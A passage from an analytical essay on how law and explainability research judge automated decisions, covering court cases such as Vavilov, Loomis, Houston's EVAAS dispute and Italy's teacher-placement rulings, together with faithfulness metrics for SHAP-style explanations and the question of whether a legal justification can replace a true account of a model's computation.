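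A challenger might find it easier to expose a contrived reason when a model is involved. The Supreme Court is reluctant to investigate motives, partly because doing so intrudes on another branch of government, but an expert could rerun a stored model without questioning any official. The census judgment leaves open whether a challenger would need to show bad faith before a court allowed a rerun.

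### How thin reasons may be

*Vavilov* was about a man born in Toronto whose parents turned out to be Russian spies. An official had cancelled his certificate of citizenship, reasoning that he fell under an exception for the children of diplomats and other foreign government employees. All the judges ruled in his favour, but Gartke notes in *Case Comment on Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* that they gave two sets of reasons.

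Canadian courts ask whether a decision shows justification, transparency and intelligibility. The official must have justified the outcome in the reasons given to the person affected, and it is not enough that someone could defend it. Even a reasonable outcome fails if the official reached it "on an improper basis". A benefits office could not meet this test just by showing that the man with the undeclared account deserved to lose his payments.

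The test still leaves officials a lot of room. Their reasons need not be perfect, mention every argument or read like a lawyer's work. Judges read them together with the evidence, published policies and earlier decisions, which may fill an apparent gap. The challenger has to show a serious flaw. American courts should likewise uphold an unclear decision if they can reasonably discern how the agency reached it, as Justice Thomas reiterates in his opinion.

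The Canadian judges said that reasons fail if a reader cannot follow the official's thinking on a critical point, or if the reasoning is circular. They added that reasons will rarely be enough if they repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and then state a conclusion. An automated letter that quotes the eligibility rule, lists the documents received and reports a refusal has this form.

Justices Abella and Karakatsanis did not accept this degree of scrutiny. According to a summary by the Supreme Court of Canada, they thought the majority's approach gave judges too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own.

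### The European duty

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. The CJEU has long held that the reasons must show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the people concerned to understand the decision and for judges to review it, but need not cover every relevant fact. When national authorities restrict rights under EU law, they have a related duty to give reasons, which the court derives from the right to an effective remedy.

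The CJEU also held, in *Michel v Parliament* (1981), that an institution must in principle send its reasons together with the decision, and that it cannot make up for leaving them out by revealing them during the court case.

European judges ask separately whether an institution gave reasons and whether those reasons are correct. A clear, complete statement can satisfy the duty to state reasons even if the reasons are wrong. The applicant must then challenge them on other grounds, for example by showing that the institution made an error of fact or misused its powers. An explanation that misdescribes a model could therefore satisfy the duty even though the decision is unlawful, but the applicant would have to discover the error to challenge it.

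### An explanation generated after the challenge

American, Canadian and EU judges all restrict reasons given after a decision, which may be inconvenient for public bodies that use AI. An office could save work by running an explanation method such as SHAP only for the few people who complain. It would argue that this adds no new reason, because a stored model will give the same score as before and the software only shows what produced it, whereas an official may invent a better reason six months later.

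The argument is partly right, because an office that kept the exact version of the model and the person's original data could recover facts about the original calculation. But the office would still have to choose a comparison group and other settings that affect the leading reason. If it chose them after a complaint, it could pick the ones that produce the list of reasons easiest to defend. The office could largely remove this objection by fixing and recording the settings in advance.

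Even an accurate list shows only which inputs affected the score, not that anyone with authority thought them proper grounds for the decision. *Chenery* requires the agency itself to have made that judgment when it acted. Under *Vavilov*, an office also may not give someone inadequate reasons and then rely on internal records that the person never saw.

The most defensible approach would be to treat a later SHAP analysis as evidence of what happened, which either side could use, but not as a substitute for reasons the office never gave. A new justification that a lawyer or a language model writes after the challenge is an even weaker substitute, because it may have no connection to the original decision.

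Canadian law may allow an exception. Administrative Law Matters' *Reasons and Reasonableness in Administrative Law* describes a long controversy about whether officials or judges may add to the reasons for a decision after it is made. In an earlier case that *Vavilov* discusses, nobody had asked an official to explain her reading of a statute. Everyone agreed that she had followed her office's established interpretation, so the judges could rely on the explanation in its past decisions as the reasons she would have given, not merely reasons she could have given. An office that had published its software's rules before the decision might use this argument, but it would be much harder to make for a model whose rules nobody had written down.

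### The secret scores of Houston's teachers

The main issue in a dispute over teacher ratings in Houston, Texas, was whether teachers could check their own ratings. In 2011 the school district licensed the rating system, EVAAS, from the SAS Institute, a software company. EVAAS compared the test results of each teacher's pupils with the statewide average, according to Courthouse News Service. The ratings counted for a significant part of teachers' evaluations and could lead to their dismissal (Education Week, 2017). The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014.

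The teachers received their scores and a general description of the method, but not the software or the information they needed to repeat the calculation. The company withheld these because it treated its algorithm as a trade secret, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. The district did not have the software either and could not verify the scores it was using.

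In May 2017 a federal judge rejected the claim that the system was too irrational for the district to use at all. Under the lenient constitutional test for that claim, a public employer may use a crude measure if it has some rational link to a legitimate aim. Courts in Tennessee had already upheld similar scores on this basis. According to Midpage's *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, one of them considered the method a blunt but permissible tool.

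The teachers did better with their claim that the procedure was unfair. The judge allowed it to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. Mistakes in the data or code could produce a wrong score, and the district would not correct just one teacher's score. Any correction would have required it to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' scores too.

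The judge did not order the company to reveal its algorithm. He reasoned that if a secret method is incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to stop the public body from using it for such decisions, and the company can keep its secret. The case settled that October, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said this ended such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

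The Houston ruling required more than a readable explanation. A letter giving the three main reasons for a low score would not have let a teacher find a coding error. The ruling comes close to requiring the kind of verification that the Vienna court wanted for CK in the Dun & Bradstreet case, but that the CJEU did not require.

### A risk score at sentencing

A year earlier, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had accepted the use of a score calculated by a secret method in a criminal case. Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges related to a drive-by shooting. Cane, in *State v. Loomis*, reports that the judge gave him the maximum sentence, based partly on a high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's scientific validity because the company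 kept its method secret, and that the program improperly took his gender into account.

Loomis had seen the report with his scores, and he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records that the program had used. Neither he nor the judge could see how the program weighed this information. The program also compared him with groups of offenders and did not predict what he would do as an individual. Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* notes that Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of whether the program worked on the state's population.

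The Wisconsin justices upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. According to the passages reproduced in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the determinative factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and reports containing a score must carry a written warning about its limitations, including the secrecy of the method.

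Requiring independent factors protects offenders from a sentence that rests on the score alone, but it does little to show whether the score influenced the judge. A judge persuaded by a high score could still cite the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record, and both reasons would be true and legally relevant. The sentencing judge in this case said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. An agency that first gave such an assurance after its decision was challenged would have had more trouble with the rule against late reasons.

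The warning has a similar weakness, since it cautions judges about the number but gives them no way to correct it. Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

### Teacher placement in Italy

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, took a stricter view of an algorithm that was probably much simpler. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used software to assign newly recruited teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces, or to a level of school they had not chosen, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. The ministry had given the teachers their assignments without explaining how the software made them.

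In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council welcomed the use of software for large, routine procedures but ruled for the teachers. It treated the algorithm as part of the administrative decision, so the ministry had to make it knowable to the people affected and to the courts, including who had designed it, how they had developed it, which data it used, and what priorities it applied. The ministry also had to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that a judge could assess whether the rule was lawful and reasonable. The teachers could win without proving where the software had gone wrong, because placements that could not be understood were defective for that reason alone.

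In judgment 8472 that December, the Council added that a human must be able to check and override an automated decision and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It also rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse, reasoning that a company that supplies tools for exercising public power must accept the transparency this requires.

The Italian standard suits software that applies rules people wrote down, such as "fill posts in order of rank, then by preference". Officials can state such a rule, and a teacher can check whether her placement followed it. A neural network trained on past placements might contain no rule that anyone could state in this form. On a strict reading of the standard, a ministry could not use such a network to place teachers.

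### Passenger screening and self-learning systems

The CJEU reached that conclusion for one kind of decision in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022). A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the law implementing an EU directive on airline passenger data. Under the directive, airlines send booking details to national authorities, which automatically compare them with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. An official reviews each match before the authorities act on it.

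The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weights of those criteria, without human intervention. It also objected to opacity, and Górski cites the case for the point that it may be impossible to trace why an AI system reached its result, which would deprive people of their right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter. The official who reviewed a match would also have no reasons to examine.

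The case concerned the validity and meaning of legislation, so the judges had no individual refusal to examine. They held that the authorities may keep the criteria and the program secret during the administrative procedure, but that the passenger must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. She must be able to do so too, unless state security requires otherwise.

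This arrangement gives the person a usable account first and reserves the full method for a reviewer who can test it. It also shows that a court can forbid the use of an unexplainable system instead of accepting a weaker explanation. The ban is limited, however, because it rests partly on the wording of one directive and is aimed at systems that alter their own criteria. A neural network that engineers train once and then freeze does not do this, though it may be just as hard to explain.

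### Spain orders the release of a program's code

In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio had reported that BOSCO was refusing some people who met the conditions. The government had withheld the code, citing security and intellectual property, and lower courts had agreed.

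Civio relied on the law on access to public information, so the judges did not have to decide whether any particular refusal had adequate reasons. But the ruling helps uncover errors that individual letters do not reveal. Someone who is told that her income is too high may accept this, even if the program has misapplied the rule to everyone in her position. A programmer who can read the code may find the mistake before any of them complains. With a trained model, the code alone would reveal much less, because the model's behaviour also depends on numerical weights learned from data.

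## How can one test whether an explanation is true of the model?

A reviewer who doubts the bank's letter can test it by experiment, even though nobody can see from a trained model's weights why it refused the phone applicant. If the bank has kept the model and the applicant's file, she can change an entry in the file, run the model again, and compare the new score with what she would expect from the letter. Researchers have developed this idea into numerical tests of faithfulness.

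For Jacovi and Goldberg, a faithful explanation has to match the model's reasoning process. No standard account exists of what that process is, so researchers have tested whatever properties they thought a good explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method is therefore unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
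- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons about them similarly. A method is therefore unfaithful if two nearly identical applicants with the same result get different explanations.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Erasing the parts that an explanation ranks highest should therefore change the decision, and erasing the lowest-ranked parts should not.

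Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and each can be wrong. Two models might refuse exactly the same real applicants, one by using income and the other by using postcodes. A regulator looking for discrimination would want to know about this difference, but under the first assumption a method that revealed it would count as unfaithful. The assumption of independent contributions fails whenever factors interact, yet the most common tests rely on it.

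They also warn against judging faithfulness by how much an explanation helps its users. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because they would trust the model less when they saw highlighted commas, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model worked. Likewise, a bank can't show that its letters are true by showing that applicants find them helpful.

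### Three common measures

Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score in favour of the decision, so that a refused applicant with file *x* has a high score. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced a measure called infidelity, which tests a feature attribution φ. The tester makes many changes *I* to the file and compares the effect that the attribution predicts with the actual effect:

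INFD = average over *I* of ( φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)] )²

Infidelity measures the error in using an attribution to predict how the score will respond to changes in the features. The predicted change in the score is φ·*I*, which multiplies each feature's attribution by the size of the change in that feature and adds up the results. An infidelity of zero means that every prediction was exactly right.

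Many explanations only name the important features. For these, *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that process text, introduced two measures. If *R* is the set of named features, then

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* deleted)

Sufficiency tests whether the named features are enough to produce the score by themselves. A low number is good because it means the score changes little when everything else is removed. Comprehensiveness tests whether the score depended on the named features, so a high number is good.

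*ERASER* also includes passages that human annotators marked as supporting the right answer. A researcher can check whether a model's explanations match these passages, but this measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude this comparison from tests of faithfulness because an explanation should be true of the model even when the model's answer is wrong.

### Keeping a factor and deleting it

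A letter that gives "the main reason" for a refusal could mean either that the reason was enough by itself or that the score depended on it. Suppose an applicant has three adverse factors, A, B and C, and the bank's model gives these scores toward refusal:

| Adverse factors in the file | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 |
| A only | 6 |
| B only | 2 |
| B and C (A deleted) | 9 |
| A and C (B deleted) | 6 |

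If the letter may name only one factor, the choice depends on the measure. Keeping only A lowers the score by 4, while keeping only B lowers it by 8, so A does better on sufficiency. Deleting A lowers the score by 1, while deleting B lowers it by 4, so B does better on comprehensiveness. The results differ because A has a large effect by itself, but B and C together have almost the same effect as all three.

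Both measures are correct, and which factor the applicant should hear about depends partly on the threshold. If the bank refuses anyone who scores 5 or more, A alone would be enough for a refusal, and deleting B would not get her approved. If it refuses only at 8 or more, no factor would be enough alone, but deleting B would get her approved and deleting A would not. Neither measure depends on the threshold, because both compare scores, not decisions.

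Infidelity also depends on which changes the tester makes to the file. Suppose that A and B together score 10, and that C alone and a file with no adverse factors both score 0. The Shapley values are then about 4.7 for A, 4.2 for B and 1.2 for C. If the tester deletes one factor at a time, the score falls by 1, 4 and 0, so the Shapley values have an infidelity of about 4.9, while an attribution of 1, 4 and 0 has an infidelity of 0. If the tester deletes all three factors at once, the score falls by 10. The Shapley values predict this exactly, while the other attribution has an infidelity of 25. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing methods achieve the lowest possible infidelity, each for a particular choice of changes. A tester can therefore strongly influence which method scores best by choosing the changes.

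Shanklin and colleagues prove that the three measures can disagree about the same decision. They construct a model with four features and three attributions for one of its decisions, and each measure ranks a different attribution best. The model is well behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers its score. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* documents conflicts between such measures for ordinary tabular data.

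### Why the measures disagree

To explain these conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues break a test of faithfulness into three choices: the comparisons (which altered inputs to try), the assessment (what counts as a good response from the model to each one), and the aggregation (how to combine the results into one number). They rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some check whether attributions match the observed changes in score. Others check whether disturbing the important features moves the score, or whether those features can support the score when the others are missing or disturbed.

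Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers choose different measures because faithfulness is "incompletely specified". They reject the idea that researchers disagree about what faithfulness means, because all eight measures judge an explanation by the model's scores and so share a standard of accuracy. They also reject measurement error as the cause, because each measure defines a different quantity. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate, but a bare list of factors does not settle what the explanation asserts about the model. Someone has to decide this by considering the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose, as Shanklin and colleagues do for credit notices.

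This argument works well for the eight measures, but the framework allows only tests that compare a fixed model's scores. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal calculation defines faithfulness differently, and none of the eight measures reflects that view.

An incomplete requirement also doesn't mean that a bank can defend any letter. The phone applicant's defaults barely affect her score, whether the tester keeps only the defaults or deletes only the defaults. The letter that blames them would therefore do badly on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

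### Disagreement between explanation methods

Explanation methods also disagree with each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to understand the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal.

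The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. Gradients measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, and a neural network predicted whether the COMPAS program had rated them high-risk. With 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data, which had 20 features, and worse still on news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which segments of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

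In a separate survey, the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the score is to each feature, while other methods divide the score's difference from a baseline among the features. For the loan model that subtracts twice the debt from income, it is true both that debt has the larger weight and that income has the larger share when the baseline is the average applicant. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since plain gradients agreed strongly with their smoothed version but not with the gradient methods that multiply by the input or use a baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,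 argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the methods start from different mathematical assumptions. They recommend that anyone who publishes an attribution also state its assumptions.

Recent studies still find these conflicts. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features for a credit-risk model, but SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. Those rankings describe the model in general rather than the decision on any one applicant. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) adds to earlier evidence that grouping ages into bands alters SHAP values. The bands changed at most 5.8 percent of the predictions, but in 45 to 94 percent of cases the SHAP values changed greatly while the prediction stayed the same.

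*XALIGN* (2026) proposes treating agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is trustworthy. On German credit data, LIME and two versions of SHAP agreed about the effects of the loan's size and length but only partly about the effect of age, so the proposal would present age as uncertain. Using disagreement as a warning is sensible, but methods that share an unsuitable baseline can produce the same misleading answer.

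*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) suggests testing an explanation method by comparing its explanations of two models that perform about equally well. If the method names a different main feature for each model, each model should be more sensitive to its own main feature than the other model is. A tester can check this by running both models. If the check passes, the method has probably found a real difference between the models.

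### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some common inferences from attributions are unreliable even when the attributions are computed correctly. For example, in a model that uses only income, the SHAP value for income is the applicant's score minus the average score. If both are 20, the value is zero, whether a higher income would raise her score steeply, lower it or leave it unchanged.

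The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its score at the baseline. If a model adds up the separate effects of its features, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own part of the model alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular gradient method that uses a baseline. Suppose someone uses such an attribution to judge whether raising a feature would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often she correctly recognises a rising score and how often she correctly recognises a falling one, each for the least favourable model. The two rates can't add up to more than 100 percent, the same total she could get by tossing a coin.

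The proof requires a model that can behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can. It also requires the baseline to include people who differ enough from her. The model's behaviour far from the applicant can then be adjusted to give any attribution without changing its behaviour near her.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing at predicting whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output and at identifying which features the output was most sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

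These findings seem to conflict with Blattner and Spiess's study of credit models, in which the better SHAP tools beat LIME. The results probably differ because the studies tested different changes. Bilodeau and colleagues changed one feature by up to a tenth of its range, while Blattner and Spiess changed four features in the applicant's favour. SHAP compares an applicant with people who may be very different from her, so it should predict the effects of large changes better than those of small ones.

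Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different result about strongly correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. If a bank retrains a model with different random numbers, the new model may rely more on income where the old one relied more on the ratio. No single ranking of all the features by importance can then be true of both models. They report that rankings were unstable in this way on 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

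Researchers have concluded that a lender's stated reason can depend on chance, but this does not make the reason false. Their result concerns features' overall importance across retrained models, while a refused applicant wants to know about the one model that scored her.

### When an explanation carries information

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless, as in Günther and colleagues' example of one that merely repeats the model's output. Their informativeness test, described earlier, excludes such cases because it requires an explanation to rule out some pattern of scores for other people that the applicant's own score left possible.

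Their proof that SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited size relies on the fact that such a tree can surround each person in a finite sample with a tiny region and give that region any score. The applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact value with hers, so the tree can change everyone else's score without changing her SHAP values. A tree with at most *K* levels cannot do this for a large enough sample, because it has at most 2ᴷ regions.

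Other explanations are informative if they come with a guarantee. A rule such as "we refuse everyone with an income under €1,000 and two defaults" is informative about trees of any size if it has no exceptions, but not if it is right only 95 percent of the time. A counterfactual is informative if it is certain to be the nearest approval, because the applicant then knows that no smaller change would have been enough. If it is just one approved application, the applicant learns nothing from it about other applications unless the model is simple. Günther and colleagues note that practical search programs find a nearby approval but can't guarantee that it is the nearest.

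The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so a regulator who gathered a thousand correct SHAP explanations still could not be certain how a sufficiently complex model would treat the next applicant.

However, the definition counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. The proofs use models with tiny, erratic regions, and a bank's normal training may be unlikely to produce such models. A reader who thinks they are improbable could reasonably learn something from an explanation that is uninformative under the definition. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of reasoning to future work.

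### Problems with deletion tests

Most tests of faithfulness remove features, which often creates inputs unlike any the model has seen. A sentence with half its words missing is no longer normal English, and a credit file can't leave age blank. If the tester fills in an average age, the file may describe a person who couldn't exist, as with the marginal version of SHAP. If the score then falls, the removed feature may have been important, or the model may be reacting unpredictably to a strange input.

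The result also depends on the replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed when the testers used different replacement values. A test may also favour a method that uses the same replacement value. Krishna and colleagues mention an alternative called "Remove and Retrain", in which the tester removes the important features and retrains the model, so that incomplete inputs resemble its training data. But this tests a new model rather than the one that made the decision.

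A provider can also cheat on these tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised language models' comprehensiveness scores without changing their accuracy, using a procedure that detects whether words have been removed from an input. On one dataset, LIME's score rose from 0.16 to 0.66, and the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. The random words then appeared about four times as faithful as LIME's explanations had before the manipulation.

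Scores can also change without cheating. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a model to identify which human rights violations applicants had alleged in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. They then added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The model's accuracy and its fairness between groups did not reliably change, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations worsened in all five training runs. An arbitrary penalty using shuffled word pairs had the same effect. An auditor therefore can't infer a model's fairness from the quality of its explanations.

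### What a reviewer may conclude from a test

Suppose the bank admits that the phone was the main reason, and the phone scores well on comprehensiveness. A reviewer can conclude that this version of the model gives this applicant a lower risk score when her phone is swapped for a particular replacement. If the new score is below the threshold, the reviewer can also conclude that the replacement would have changed the decision. The reviewer cannot conclude that the phone alone was enough for a refusal, that no other factor mattered as much, or that the model treats other owners of the phone the same way.

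A failed test has similar limits. In the three-factor example, a letter naming A would do badly on the deletion test, although A alone accounts for a score of 6 out of 10. If the letter meant that A was a serious problem by itself, the test has not refuted it. The reviewer therefore has to decide what the letter means before choosing a test. A bank that chooses the test after seeing the results can pick the one its letter passes.

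For a single refusal, a reviewer may not need a general measure. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. In their experiments, they tested how a model responded to a feature by making 20 copies of a case with slightly different values. A reviewer could have the bank run the applicant's file without the defaults, then with several other common phones, and then with both changes. The applicant could understand the results, because they would be approvals and refusals. The reviewer should choose the replacements herself, because the bank could pick convenient ones. They should also be realistic, so that a model that detects incomplete files is less likely to detect the test.

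Even a thorough set of runs would not establish whether the bank was entitled to take the phone into account, since an explanation can be faithful to a model that refuses people because of their ethnic origin.

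## Can a sound justification stand in for a true account of the computation?

A true account of the phone applicant's score would explain why the model rejected her, but it would not show that the bank was right to refuse her. Górski therefore wants refused borrowers to receive a legal justification. Others go further and argue that a good justification is enough even when nobody can explain the model.

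### The case for justification

Górski builds on his distinction between reaching a conclusion and defending it. Methods such as SHAP and LIME concern only how a model reached its result, but a borrower who wants to contest a refusal needs arguments that she can answer. In earlier studies, some of them his own, lawyers who saw text with the most influential words highlighted were unsure how to interpret it, because they were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument. These studies are only indirect evidence about borrowers reading letters.

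His justification would set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument from them to the result. He compares the bank to a judge who relies on an expert witness. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but they may not simply write that an expert has decided the case. Similarly, a bank should not simply write that the score was too low.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make the fullest case for accepting a justification alone in *Justifiability and AI*. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. For example, a man might donate blood solely to learn whether he has an infectious disease. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone at risk. Babic and colleagues argue that explanation methods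 are supposed to provide motivating reasons but do not, whereas people can give normative reasons for using a model they do not understand. Similarly, doctors prescribe paracetamol because it works, although researchers still do not fully know how.

In another of their examples, an algorithm has placed a patient named Tom low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his place, a hospital would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his life expectancy with those of other patients, and might insist that race must never count. But the hospital cannot uphold that rule without finding out whether race affected the ranking. The ranking itself may reveal a gross bias, such as when every healthy young Black patient is ranked below every older, sicker white one, but it may not reveal a subtle one.

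Babic and colleagues also imagine a transparent organ allocation algorithm that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. They use it to show that people can understand a system and still not trust it. But the example also supports requiring a true account of the computation, because a justification that listed only the medical factors would convince a patient until she learned that the algorithm also considered her car.

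### The comparison with judges

Judges give reasons without recording everything that influenced them, and *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) provides evidence that the stated reasons can differ widely from the actual influences. Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal, varying a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other points of law and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

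The effect of sympathy may not be general. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no such effect. They also found at best weak evidence that the law made a difference, which gives little support for treating written reasons as true accounts of how judges decide.

Legal systems tolerate a gap between the reasons given for a decision and its actual causes. As Babic and colleagues point out, an American appeal court reviews the reasons that the trial judge gave, even if it suspects that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor. Babic and colleagues make an exception for a judge who took a bribe. Some causes therefore taint a decision however good the written reasons are, and discrimination by a credit model is a similar case.

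Judges' reasons also differ from a letter written by software in ways that weaken the comparison. Writing reasons is supposed to improve judges' thinking, as it does officials', and Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* describes the expectation that it also limits judges' discretion. A letter that software writes after a refusal does neither. An expert can rerun a stored model with a different phone, but nobody can rerun a judge's deliberations with a different defendant. A prejudiced judge affects only her own cases, while a bank may apply one model to every applicant. The comparison therefore supports accepting reasons from an official who considered the case and adopted them, but gives little support to accepting a letter that played no part in the decision.

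### When a rule settles the outcome

A justification works best where a rule determines the result. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, describe a man in San Diego who lost his food assistance under CalFresh, California's version of the federal programme. The county wrote that his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41, made up of $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, and the higher of the two limits the county considered was $2,082.

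If these facts are correct and no exception applies, he does not qualify. This conclusion holds whether the county decided with a neural network, with a spreadsheet or at random. The justification also gave him something to dispute. He testified that someone had told him his unemployment benefit would not count, but the regulation counts it, as anyone could confirm by reading it.

A valid derivation shows that a person does not qualify, but not why the office examined her file. If a fraud model flagged the man with the undeclared bank account because of his phone, the office may still be right to stop his payments, even though it never checked people with other phones who also had undeclared accounts. Górski mentions the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families. A sound justification for each decision would not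 have revealed that pattern of discrimination.

A correct derivation can also leave out other grounds for refusal. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for public housing with assets above $100,000 and a suitable home of its own. Either fact bars the family. A letter that mentions only the assets fully justifies the refusal, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will fail again because of the home. Such overlaps are common in the rules themselves. In a simplified version of the federal food assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of circumstances that led to refusal involved at least two separate reasons. (These are possible cases, not a count of real applicants.)

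Many rules also contain terms such as "good cause" that an official has to interpret. The law may then permit either result, so deriving one does not show that the other would have been wrong. Even when the derivation is sound, a court may refuse to consider it if the office thought of it only after the decision was challenged.

### When a prediction is the only ground

A bank usually refuses a loan because it expects the applicant not to repay. When that expectation comes entirely from a model, a justification for the refusal has to support the model's prediction. The bank could show that the model predicts well for similar applicants, that the bank may lawfully use the inputs, and that the threshold is reasonable. It would also have to say which of the applicant's circumstances led to the prediction. Citing a fact that played no part in her score would not meet this requirement, because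 the model would have made the same prediction without it.

The bank might reply that the phone applicant's two defaults are a good reason in their own right, since its written policy allows only one. The reply succeeds only if the bank follows the policy. Suppose that the model treats three otherwise similar applicants as follows:

| Applicant | Defaults in the past year | Phone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
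| The phone applicant | 2 | Old | Refused |
| Second applicant | 2 | New | Approved |
| Third applicant | 0 | Old | Refused |

The bank lends to someone with two defaults and refuses someone with none. Its policy provides a ground for refusing the phone applicant, but the bank does not refuse other people on that ground, so the letter does not justify treating her differently from the second applicant. As noted earlier, the letter may also hide unlawful discrimination.

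In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi see a related conflict in public administration. They argue that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting their agency, and that officials compromise this when they rely on predictions that nobody can understand.

Górski's own proposal partly ties the justification to the computation. He suggests having a language model write the justification from the details of the case and the output of a technical explanation method, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. If the technical output is accurate and the letter has to agree with it, the justification rests on what the decision model did. But he does not require that agreement, and without it the language model could write the letter about the applicant's defaults even if the technical output doesn't support that.

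### A provider with opposed interests

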